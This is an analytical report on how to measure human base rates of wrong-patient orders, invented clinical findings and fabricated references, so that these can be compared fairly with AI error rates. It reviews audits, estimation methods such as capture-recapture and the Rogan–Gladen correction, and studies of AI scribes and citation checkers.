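Retract-and-reorder provides a count of human errors together with a count of the opportunities to make them, which is missing for stopped school buses. It also shows that an error can be rare per opportunity and still happen often. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, note that clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the correct patient, and cite an estimate of about 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States.

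The measure detects only errors that the clinician who made them notices and corrects quickly. It misses orders that pharmacists cancel, which made up nearly half of the medication ordering errors in one study described by Garrod and colleagues. The time limit also affects the count. In a preliminary analysis of drugs ordered at the wrong frequency, Spector and colleagues extended the limit from 10 minutes to 30. The number of events rose from 8,560 to 13,186, while the share confirmed in interviews stayed at about 85%. If wrong-patient orders follow a similar pattern, the 10-minute rule misses many real errors.

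Retract-and-reorder also misses errors that nobody notices before they affect the patient. Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, tried to include these by combining two sources. Among 293,039 orders for scans involving radiation, retract-and-reorder found 148 wrong-patient orders, and reports to New York State's incident system added three in which the wrong patient received radiation. On these figures, clinicians caught about 50 errors for each one that got through. But an automatic search found the caught errors, while the count of those that got through came from incident reports. If hospitals reported only one in ten of the latter, the ratio would be about five to one.

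The same rule could undercount the errors of an AI system that places orders. The measure relies on the person who made the error noticing it, so a system that never detected its own mistakes would never cancel an order and would have a recorded error rate of zero. A fair comparison would need a way to find wrong-patient orders that does not depend on who corrects them.

### Estimating what every method missed

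Auditors can use the overlap between two lists of hospital errors to estimate how many errors are on neither list, as the San Francisco ride-hail study did with crashes. The technique is called capture-recapture because zoologists first used it to estimate animal populations. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* dates its use on human populations to 1949.

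Suppose that a hospital's staff report 12 errors of some type in a year, that chart reviewers find 30, and that six errors are on both lists. The reviewers found six of the 12 reported errors, or half. If they also found half of all the errors, the total is

12 × 30 / 6 = 60

The two lists contain 36 different errors between them, so both methods missed an estimated 24 others. Because this formula tends to be biased when the numbers are small, analysts often use Chapman's version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 13 × 31 / 7 − 1, or about 57 errors in total.

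*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which applied the method at a French hospital, lists the conditions for using it. Both sources must use the same definition of a case and cover the same place and period, and the analyst must recognise every case that appears in both. The sources must also be independent, meaning that a case in one source is no more likely than any other case to appear in the second.

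Hospital data probably violate the last condition, because some errors are much more conspicuous than others. If a patient stops breathing after an overdose, staff will file a report and write a long entry in the chart, but they may do neither for a slightly late antibiotic. The table shows how the same two lists could come from 180 errors instead of 60 if staff report 40% of the conspicuous errors and 2.5% of the others, and reviewers find 70% and 10%.

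| | Conspicuous errors | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that happened | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| On the staff's list | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| On the reviewers' list | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| On both lists, on average | 5.6 | 0.4 | 6 |

The formula still gives 60, a third of the true number, because almost all of the six shared errors are conspicuous ones, which make chart review look much more thorough than it is. Applying the formula separately to each group would give the right answers, 20 and 160, but only if the analyst could sort the errors into these groups and had enough data. The expected overlap in the second group is 0.4 errors, so most hospitals would find no shared errors there and could not use the formula for that group. The estimate would also leave out errors that neither method could detect.

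The estimate can also be too high if the methods detect different kinds of events. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* compared record review with complaints, claims and incident reports in Dutch hospitals. Reviewers found harmful events in the records of 441 patients, 348 patients were the subject of a report or complaint, and 16 were in both groups. The formula would give almost 9,600 harmed patients. But many of the 348 cases may have involved no injury, so the small overlap doesn't show that the reviewers missed thousands of harmed patients.

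The study by Classen and colleagues doesn't allow an estimate either. Its counts of 354, 35 and 4 add up to the total of 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the team credited each event to only one method. If the overlap is zero, the formula divides by zero.

### Disagreement and hindsight

Reviewers can read the same chart and disagree about whether it shows an error. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review of trigger-tool studies in which reviewers agreed on 83% to 94% of judgements. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The average kappa in those studies was 0.65.

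When errors are rare, the percentage of charts on which reviewers agree can be very misleading. Suppose two reviewers each find errors in ten of 1,000 charts, but never in the same chart. They still agree on 980 charts, or 98%, although they disagree about every chart in which either of them found an error. An audit of a rare error therefore needs to report how often reviewers agreed on the positive cases. It also needs to allow for false positives, which accumulate when nearly all the charts are sound.

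Reviewers still make much of the decision when an audit uses triggers. In *Development and evaluation of a German Paediatric Trigger Tool*, an August 2026 study of children in hospital, reviewers found harm in 21% of admissions but confirmed only 9.7% of the positive triggers. A slightly stricter or more lenient team could have found a noticeably different rate of harm in the same records.

Hospital staff and outside auditors also disagree about which events count as harm. In the inspector general's audit, according to Open Minds, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, or about 60 of the 266 events. If the staff were right about all of them, hospitals would have missed about 34% of the remaining events, instead of 49% of all 266. The auditors may have been wrong about some, because a patient's illness can produce the same symptoms as a mistake in treatment.

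Judging whether harm was preventable is harder still, because reviewers know how the patient's stay ended. A doctor's reasonable decision to wait for a test result can look careless to a reviewer who knows that the patient collapsed an hour later. Spector and colleagues cite estimates that 23% to 43% of harmful events are preventable. Part of that range may come from differences between patients, and part from differences in how severely reviewers judge decisions in hindsight. Hiding the outcome from reviewers would reduce the problem, but the later pages of a chart often reveal the outcome.

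When an audit compares people with an AI system, reviewers should not know whether a person or the system made each decision. Otherwise, a reviewer who expects AI systems to make strange errors might call a decision an error when the system made it and a judgement call when a person did. Reviewers also have to assume that the events described in the chart took place. If a clinician recorded a normal finding from an examination that never happened, the entry would look like any other normal finding, and chart review and trigger tools would probably both miss it.

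## Do clinicians write findings that never happened, as AI note-writers do?

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, sometimes record a physical examination that never took place. Researchers who compared clinicians' notes with their actions have also found many recorded examinations that no observer saw, even though clinicians know whether they examined the patient. Doctors seem unlikely to make some of the scribes' other errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of using a scribe in a cardiology clinic, describes "non-human errors" such as turning the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care.

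### Errors in notes drafted by AI

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes against transcripts of the consultations. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote most of the notes. The doctors found no support in the transcript for 191 sentences (1.47%), and judged that 84 of these (44%) could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. They also judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, though only 17% of these omissions were serious.

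The 1.47% combines notes from 18 experiments with different instructions, so it isn't the error rate of any one tool. The experiments apparently included one in which clinicians wrote the notes and one that started from a deliberately bad note. The figure is also a rate per sentence, which looks lower than a rate per note. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the unsupported sentences were scattered at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one.

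*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in outpatient clinics in mid-2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the rated drafts and omissions in 18%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm. The physicians rated drafts from their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, so a physician who had forgotten whether they asked about chest pain couldn't tell whether the scribe had invented the answer.

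Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, avoided this problem by checking seven products against transcripts of eight acted consultations. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors and hallucinations 7.8%, but doctors rated 18.8% of the hallucinations as at least very relevant to care, compared with 5.3% of the omissions. One of their examples of a hallucination is a note that records "no chest pain" when nobody had mentioned it.

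The most recent audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), covers three commercial scribes as of the summer of 2026. The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. AI models flagged possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one that seemed important. At least one of these errors went unrefuted in 31.3% of the notes. The figure falls to 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented.

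Two of the three scribes turned what patients had said on the telephone into examination findings. In one call, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible, yet the note included an examination section describing the patient's rash. Such errors occurred in ten consultations. Fox and colleagues reported a count rather than a rate because they did not know how many of the other consultations had also taken place without an examination.

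### Examinations that observers did not see

Researchers came closer to measuring a rate for people in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019). They studied nine emergency residents, who are doctors in specialist training, during 180 patient visits at two hospitals. Trained observers followed the residents and ticked off each step of the physical examination on a checklist, while audio recorders captured the conversation. The residents believed the study was about how they spent their time.

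The team counted an examination only if the note implied something an observer could see, such as listening to the lungs with a stethoscope. The notes documented 1,429 such examinations of a body system, and observers confirmed 760 of them (53.2%). Residents also documented asking about symptoms in 1,961 body systems, of which the recordings supported 38.5%. That figure treats the stock phrase that all other systems were negative as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Ignoring the phrase raises it to 54.2%.

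Some of the unconfirmed examinations may have happened. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a quick or subtle step, and residents may have seen patients when no observer was there. A senior doctor also signed each note and could have examined the patient separately. But observers would have had to miss a lot to account for all the unconfirmed examinations. If they missed one real examination in ten, about 41% of the documented examinations would still not have happened.

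The pattern of unconfirmed examinations also suggests that observer error isn't the main explanation. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers confirmed 52 of 55 documented examinations of that part of the body, but only 6 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose or throat. They could evidently recognise an ear, nose or throat examination, because they confirmed all eight documented for patients who had come about those parts of the body. Most likely, residents examined what seemed relevant and also documented examinations they hadn't done.

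A recorded finding may be true even if the examination did not happen. For example, most people who come to hospital with stomach pain have normal ears. But the record is still false about what the doctor did, and a later reader can't tell whether the doctor examined the ears or assumed they were normal. Some of the unconfirmed examinations were also relevant to the patient's complaint, including 4 of 38 heart or lung examinations in patients with chest pain or shortness of breath.

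Berdahl and colleagues concluded only that some notes may not accurately represent what physicians did. In a later article, *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation* (2020), the team wrote that physicians "consistently overrepresented their actions" in parts of the record. This stronger wording fits the residents they watched, but nine residents from one training programme aren't enough to estimate a rate for doctors in general. Three of the original twelve also withdrew when they learned the study's real purpose, and their notes may have been less accurate than the others'.

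### What share of skipped steps gets recorded anyway

Berdahl and colleagues' figure is a share of the examinations that residents documented. A base rate for this error type would be a share of the examinations that clinicians skipped, since each of those is a chance to record something that did not happen. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* reports figures of this kind. In one study, medical records had a specificity of 93% for blood-pressure measurement, meaning that they listed a measurement in 7% of the visits where an audio recording gave no evidence of one. Some of those measurements may have been real, because a nurse can take blood pressure in another room and a doctor can take it without speaking.

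Another study in the review compared records with the accounts of people trained to act as patients. Doctors had recorded 36% of the necessary actions that these patients said were skipped, and 19% of the unnecessary ones. Berdahl and colleagues found unconfirmed examinations mostly where they mattered least. Both findings could be right, despite the apparent contradiction. If doctors seldom skip a relevant examination, few of the relevant examinations in their notes will be false, even if they often record the ones they do skip.

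*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits to the US Department of Veterans Affairs with the notes 11 clinicians wrote. Thirty-one notes accurately reflected the conversation on issues that patients raised, and 21 did so on issues that clinicians raised. The Supper, a newsletter, reports that almost half the notes contained information nobody had mentioned during the visit. Some of that information could have come from the patient's earlier records and been correct.

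Note-writing software makes it easy for clinicians to record things they haven't done. Templates fill in normal findings, and clinicians can copy text from one day's note to the next. Fox and colleagues cite work by Wrenn and colleagues in which 54% to 78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated earlier notes, and *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* gives a figure of up to 76%. These are not error rates, because copied text, such as a patient's family history, can still be accurate. A copied examination is false if nobody repeated the examination, but the amount of duplicated text doesn't show how often that happens. Berdahl and colleagues could not determine how many of their unconfirmed findings came from templates or copying.

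### AI and clinician notes judged side by side

Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven British general practitioners invent 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations. GPT-4 and a practitioner each summarised every record in about 100 words, following the same instructions. Three other practitioners then rated both summaries without being told who had written them. On average they gave the clinicians' summaries 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's 7.00, but found GPT-4 less likely to leave out important information.

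The raters' comments identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. With so few errors, GPT-4's true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the clinicians' rate to a little over twice that rate. The raters used the word "hallucination" for one of GPT-4's errors and for none of the clinicians'. In that error, which a tired doctor could easily make too, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was worsening, when the record showed that the patient had simply tolerated the lower dose.

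An author summarising a written record has little reason to invent an examination. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to real note-writing. An AI scribe and a physician each wrote a note for 97 outpatient visits, working from the same recordings and transcripts, and two reviewers assessed both notes for each visit. The reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians', a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

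The study came from Suki, which makes the scribe, so commercial bias probably doesn't explain the scribe's less flattering result. But the physicians had not conducted the visits, so they had no memory of the patients. They also had none of the usual pressure to finish one note before the next patient. One physician wrote all the notes in each specialty, so the 20% comes from five people. It may be too high or too low for doctors writing up their own visits.

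Other comparisons differ on whether clinicians or models are more accurate. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, language models adapted to the task hallucinated less often than medical experts did. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the model's notes scored 4.52. Asgari and colleagues applied their own error list to notes that clinicians had written from transcripts, and found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than in the AI notes.

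Asgari and colleagues also claim that GPT-4, given their best instructions, made fewer errors than people do. They compare serious errors in the AI notes with errors of any severity in human notes from another study. Those human notes averaged one error and four omissions each. When minor omissions are counted, GPT-4 left out 3.4 items per note with one of the two best versions of the instructions, only slightly fewer than people did.

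### One false sentence, two names

Draper and colleagues count "no chest pain" as a hallucination when an AI scribe writes it about a symptom nobody mentioned, while Berdahl and colleagues count the same words in a resident's note as unsubstantiated documentation. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a report of a trial in outpatient clinics, defines a hallucination as something an AI system generates. In that trial, 47% of surveyed staff reported hallucinations, including invented blood-pressure readings. Nobody appears to have asked them how often their own notes contained readings that no one had taken.

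Because researchers study the two under different names, they also count them in different ways.

| Study | Who wrote the notes | What reviewers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Mostly GPT-4 | Sentences without support in the transcript | 1.47% of sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | An AI scribe | Drafts with invented content, as the physician remembered the visit | 11.5% of drafts |
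| Palm and colleagues | An AI scribe | Notes with hallucinations | 31% of notes |
| Palm and colleagues | Physicians using recordings | Notes with hallucinations | 20% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | Three AI scribes | Notes with any error that survived the panel, including omissions | 31.3% of notes |
| Berdahl and colleagues | Emergency residents | Documented examinations that no observer saw | 46.8% of documented examinations |

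The first and last rows can't be used to say that residents invent findings 32 times as often as GPT-4 does, because most sentences in a note don't report an examination. Even among studies of AI notes, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%.

Part of the spread in error rates comes from how strictly reviewers judge. Fox and colleagues had one AI model judge the same 1,295 possible errors under two sets of instructions. The model upheld 9.3% when told to reject any it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

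Reviewers also disagree about when an inference becomes an invention. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that writing a clinical note involves interpretation, and that strict checking against the transcript penalises valid inferences. For example, a patient may describe a tight chest on climbing stairs, and the note may call it exertional chest tightness. According to Fox and colleagues, when Vachhani and colleagues counted reasonable inferences as supported, the share flagged in the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%.

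Palm and colleagues' standard flagged a fifth of physicians' notes. Fox and colleagues remark that such a result reflects the standard as much as the product. They may be right that the standard was strict, but they seem to assume that physicians rarely write unsupported statements, and the observations of residents give reason to doubt that.

### How to audit both fairly

A fair audit would compare AI and clinician notes on the same visits. One way is to run the AI scribe during every visit and decide at random whether the clinician sees its draft. Auditors can then compare the hidden drafts with the notes clinicians wrote unaided, and the drafts clinicians saw with the versions they signed.

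Auditors need to score the draft and the signed version separately because clinicians can remove a scribe's errors or add their own. Most of the AI studies examined drafts, but Berdahl and colleagues examined signed notes. In the outpatient pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left about 15% of drafts untouched. These figures don't measure how many errors remained, since a correct draft needs no editing. Comparing the signed notes from the two groups of visits would show whether the scribe made the final record more accurate.

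The audit also needs video or an observer in the room, because a sound recording can't show whether an examination took place. If a doctor says "lungs clear" without listening to the lungs, an auditor with only a transcript would accept the finding, whether the doctor or the AI wrote the note. If the doctor listens in silence and writes down the result, that auditor might call it an invention. Video is feasible, at least in hospitals. *Lost in transcription* describes a study that used a small camera to record 135 surgical ward-round encounters and compared the recordings with the case notes. But clinicians may write more careful notes if they know what the auditors are looking for, so Berdahl and colleagues concealed their purpose at first.

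Auditors should use the same list of error types, such as "recorded an examination that did not happen", for clinicians and AI systems, and count the opportunities for each type of error. The list also needs rules, set in advance, on whether reasonable inferences count as errors and whether a note-writer may use the patient's earlier records. Clinicians and AI systems should have access to the same records.

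Removing the author's name is not enough to hide who wrote a note. Shemtob and colleagues' raters correctly identified the author of about 90% of the summaries, presumably from the style. Auditors could have someone break each note into single statements, reword them uniformly and mix them together, so that reviewers judge one claim at a time. The mix should include statements that nobody has flagged, to measure the reviewers' false-positive rate. Two clinicians who checked samples of Fox and colleagues' results upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 of the confirmed errors. They also upheld all 13 of the possible errors that the panel had rejected, so they may have tended to agree with anything flagged.

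Even if the same reviewers checked both clinicians' and AI systems' notes, the comparison would still depend partly on how strict the reviewers were. The share of possible errors upheld differed between products by a factor of 4.5 under Fox and colleagues' strict instructions, but by a factor of only 1.2 under their lenient ones. Auditors should therefore report the comparison under both a strict and a lenient standard. A few hundred visits would probably be enough for an error as common as the residents' unconfirmed examinations, but rarer invented findings would need the much larger samples that the rule of three implies.

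## Can records from before AI tools supply the missing human rate?

Anyone can still check whether a work cited in a 2015 paper exists, whereas nobody can now check whether a doctor examined a patient's ears in a 2015 consultation. People produced almost all the references in papers and court filings that predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If they invented any, those references should still be there to count. Several teams have searched large archives for invented references, mostly to find out how many came from AI tools.

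### How much the rate has risen

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for each reference by title:

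- A search of two large databases of academic work matched 95.1% of the references.
- A language model then removed items that were not academic references, such as web pages, which left 2.33% unmatched.
- The team extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
- Finally, they looked up the rest in Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers citing the same title.

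The share of references still unmatched was roughly steady until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 it was above its earlier level by 0.39 percentage points on arXiv, 0.21 on bioRxiv, 1.91 on SSRN and 0.27 in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

These figures measure an increase, and they don't reveal how many references people invented before 2023. Let h be the share of references that people invent, m the share that are real but that the search can't match, and a the share that AI tools invent. The old unmatched level is h + m and the new one is a + h + m, so the excess is

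(a + h + m) − (h + m) = a

Subtracting the earlier rate of unmatched references from the later one cancels out the human rate. Suppose that 0.50% of arXiv references were unmatched before 2023, a made-up figure, and 0.89% in August 2025. The excess is 0.39 percentage points, however many of the earlier references people had invented. If they had invented none, AI tools introduced a new error. If they had invented a fifth of the 0.50%, AI tools made an old error about five times as common. Zhao and colleagues inspected some unmatched references and attributed them to formatting faults and works missing from the databases. This suggests that people had invented only a small share of the earlier unmatched references, but it doesn't show how small.

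The calculation also assumes that h and m stayed the same, but they may have changed, because authors who cite non-existent works tend to be newcomers. On arXiv, they had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. If newcomers also cite more obscure work, some of the excess references are real but missing from the databases. But papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI also had more unmatched references, so AI tools probably account for most of the rise.

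Peer review seems to remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the apparently invented references were still there. Editors had even less reason to look for invented references before 2023, so older journals probably still contain most of the ones people made up.

### Audits that start in 2023 or check selectively

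In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 references to non-existent works, in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

The 2023 figure may not be a purely human baseline, because ChatGPT was already available. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) quotes the team's argument that, with 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, AI-assisted papers would appear from mid-2024 onward. With that delay, however, a paper submitted in December 2022 would have appeared between March and July 2023. People could also have produced some of the 2023 fabrications without AI. Topaz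 and colleagues mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts), neither of which requires a language model. Running the same software on papers from before 2023 would help show how much of the 2023 rate is human.

Even then, the result would be a minimum. The team checked only references that carried a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the total. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could detect it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. By late 2025 the team was finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or about one in 7,700 of the references it checked. Zhao and colleagues, who audited the same archive, PubMed Central, found an excess of 0.27%, or one in 370, which is about 20 times as high. Both audits show a steep rise in the rate.

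Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) included papers from before ChatGPT in *Testing Our Foundations*. They examined 113,588 references in computing education papers published between 2021 and April 2026, and confirmed 30 as fabricated. All 30 were in papers from 2025 and 2026. The team applied the same filters to every year, so this is good evidence of an increase in fabricated references.

It doesn't show that the earlier rate was zero, because the team hand-checked only 464 candidates for fabrication. Their software failed to match 73,968 references to a record in the publisher's library. Of these, 904 seemed to cite a computing education venue, and the team hand-checked only the 239 that a further title search also failed to find. The other 225 candidates had titles that matched a real paper but serious errors in the authors' names. If someone writing in 2021 had invented an article in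 a psychology journal, no reviewer would have looked for it. Even if a complete check of 50,000 older references found no inventions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 17,000, by the rule of three.

### When the audit makes the errors

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. A reader's question led İlter to recheck the result and withdraw it in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The corrected rate is 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%.

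The original software flagged 939 citations, and none of them was a fabrication. It read the references from PDF files, where the space between a paper's identifier and the next word often disappeared. The software then looked up the identifier and the word together, found nothing and recorded the citation as a phantom. Another 208 of the flagged items matched no reference in the papers and were probably fragments of tables and captions. The software also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

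For the new audit, İlter took the references from the authors' source files, which removed most of these faults. The first automated pass still marked 49 references as probable fabrications when only five were, and it missed the other eight fabrications. Most of the fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications. One gives the correct arXiv identifier for a well-known paper but an invented list of authors, so looking up the identifier seems to confirm the reference. İlter settled the doubtful cases by hand with help from an AI assistant, and no second person independently checked the verdicts.

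From these numbers, the first pass had a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, since it flagged 44 of some 9,000 real references. That sounds low, but it is more than three times the rate of fabrication. The effect on an audit of old papers would be worse, because inventions are presumably rarer there. Let p be the true share of invented references, s the sensitivity (the share of inventions that the software flags) and f the false-positive rate. The apparent rate A is

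A = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (A − f) / (s − f)

Suppose people invented 0.01% of references, and the software catches 90% of the invented references and wrongly flags 0.5% of the real ones. The table shows the expected results for a million references.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
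|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real references | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,090 | about 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

The apparent rate is 0.51%, about 50 times the true one, and only about 2% of the flags are correct. The correction recovers the true rate:

(0.509% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.01%

But this correction works only if the auditor knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. An auditor who thought it was 0.4% would estimate the rate of invented references at 0.12%, which is 12 times too high, and one who thought it was 0.52% would get a negative number. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 1.9 million references already known to be real. The correction also fails when the software can't tell invented references from real ones, as in İlter's original audit.

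Before-and-after comparisons are more robust. If the software's error rates stay the same, subtracting the old apparent rate from the new one gives

A₂ − A₁ = (p₂ − p₁)(s − f)

The false positives cancel out, and a sensitivity of 90% makes the increase look only about a tenth smaller than it is. The archives are therefore good evidence that invented references have become more common, but much weaker evidence of how common they used to be.

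In the audit by Topaz and colleagues, 91% of the software's flags were correct in a sample of 500 entries. That implies about 360 false flags in 2.47 million papers, or about 1.5 per 10,000. If false flags were equally common every year, they would make up more than a third of the roughly four fabrications per 10,000 papers reported for 2023, but only about 3% of those reported for early 2026. The human rate would therefore be lower than the 2023 figure, and the increase since 2023 would be larger than the reported twelvefold.

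Ready-made checking tools are much less accurate. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references. The references came from only three documents, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. But an old archive contains few invented references, so a tool with an error rate anywhere near this range would mostly flag sound ones.

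### Checking every flag by hand

Instead of correcting for false positives, people can check every flagged reference. In the example above, they would have to check 5,090 references to find 90 invented ones. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) did this for conference papers on language processing. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, and they confirmed a non-existent reference in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. They didn't examine any papers from before ChatGPT.

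In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a hand-checked human rate. They ran software on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers presented at eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. The software flagged 2,530 references for which it found no sufficiently similar title. Sixteen people spent about a month checking them and judged 739 to be invalid. They could not trace 603 of these to any publication, and the other 136 cited a real work with serious mistakes. The table compares the audits in which people checked the flagged references.

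| Audit | Flagged for checking | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 | 29% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 | 10% |
| Denny and colleagues | 464 references | 30 | 6% |
| İlter, second audit | 326 references | 13 | 4% |
| İlter, original audit | 939 references | 0 | 0% |

Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers in each year from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. Roughly 150 to 200 of the 20,305 papers from 2020 to 2022 had an invalid reference, and almost none of these can be due to ChatGPT. Blaming AI for every invalid reference in 2025 would overstate its contribution by a factor of about two.

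These figures allow a rough estimate of the human rate. The papers averaged 39 references, and those with any invalid references averaged 1.2 invalid ones. If about 82% of the invalid references in the early years were untraceable, as in the whole dataset, about one reference in 4,000 to 5,000 was untraceable before ChatGPT. The true rate may be lower, because references invented by AI in 2025 probably raised the untraceable share in the whole dataset.

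An untraceable reference may still refer to a real document. A 2022 computer security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but the reference lists no authors and the conference proceedings contain no such paper. Someone may have invented it or cited a manuscript that was never published. Xu and colleagues suspect that some untraceable references are to internal or restricted documents. The software could also have missed inventions whose titles closely resembled real ones. An estimate of one in 4,000 to 5,000 is therefore a plausible upper limit on the inventions this method could detect at these conferences, rather than a human base rate.

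Copying also makes errors harder to count. Sixteen papers cite the same machine learning paper under the same wrong title, probably because a website's "cite" button supplied it. An auditor who counted 16 errors would treat one mistake as 16 independent ones. Another untraceable article exists only in Google Scholar's record of the papers that cite it. Zhao and colleagues' final step accepts a title that several papers cite, so it could accept an invented title that had spread by copying, whether a person or an AI tool invented it.

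### Invented cases in court

The best-known count of invented court cases can't supply a human rate, because it includes only errors attributed to AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 legal decisions as of 17 May 2026, the earliest from 2023. A decision normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. According to its description, the database doesn't track the wider set of all fake citations. It also omits inventions that nobody noticed, and judges have probably looked harder for them since the first cases made the news.

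Some of the database's entries may be human errors. In May 2023 an Australian court found that the authorities cited by a man representing himself did not exist, and remarked that he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. The database lists AI use in that case as implied. If he had filed the same document in 2019, the court would have needed another explanation, and the case would not be in the database.

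In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson state that made-up citations were "exceedingly rare before generative AI", but they give no rate. Their paper *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points to an older case, discussed in a 2009 court document from Puerto Rico.

No published study appears to have audited older filings for invented cases, but this paper reports a similar check. To build a test for citation-checking software, the team collected 323 briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. The briefs contained 27,949 distinct citations, of which 2,854 (10.2%) were missing from CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Most of the missing citations were in the formats of Westlaw and Lexis, two subscription databases, so they probably refer to real cases that CourtListener lacks. The team left them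 unaltered in the test.

Those lawyers' raw 10.2% can't be compared directly with the chatbot error rate reported by Liu and colleagues, who checked citations in Westlaw as well as CourtListener. When they asked ChatGPT models to draft legal documents, GPT-5.1 invented or misidentified 6.57% of the cases it cited. If someone also searched Westlaw for the lawyers' 2,854 missing citations and found every case, the rule of three would put the lawyers' rate of non-existent cases below about one in 9,300, provided that the citations were independent.

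The software did find more than ten human errors in the old briefs. One brief cites *Vela v. City of Houston* as "216 F.3d 659", but the correct volume is 276. Liu and colleagues call this a typo, and surely they are right. Yet in their experiment with ChatGPT, they counted a citation as hallucinated if the case name did not match the volume and page number. Under that rule, the lawyer's error would also count as a hallucination. An AI tool can presumably get a digit wrong too, so a fair comparison needs to apply the same rule to both.

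### What an audit of old filings would need

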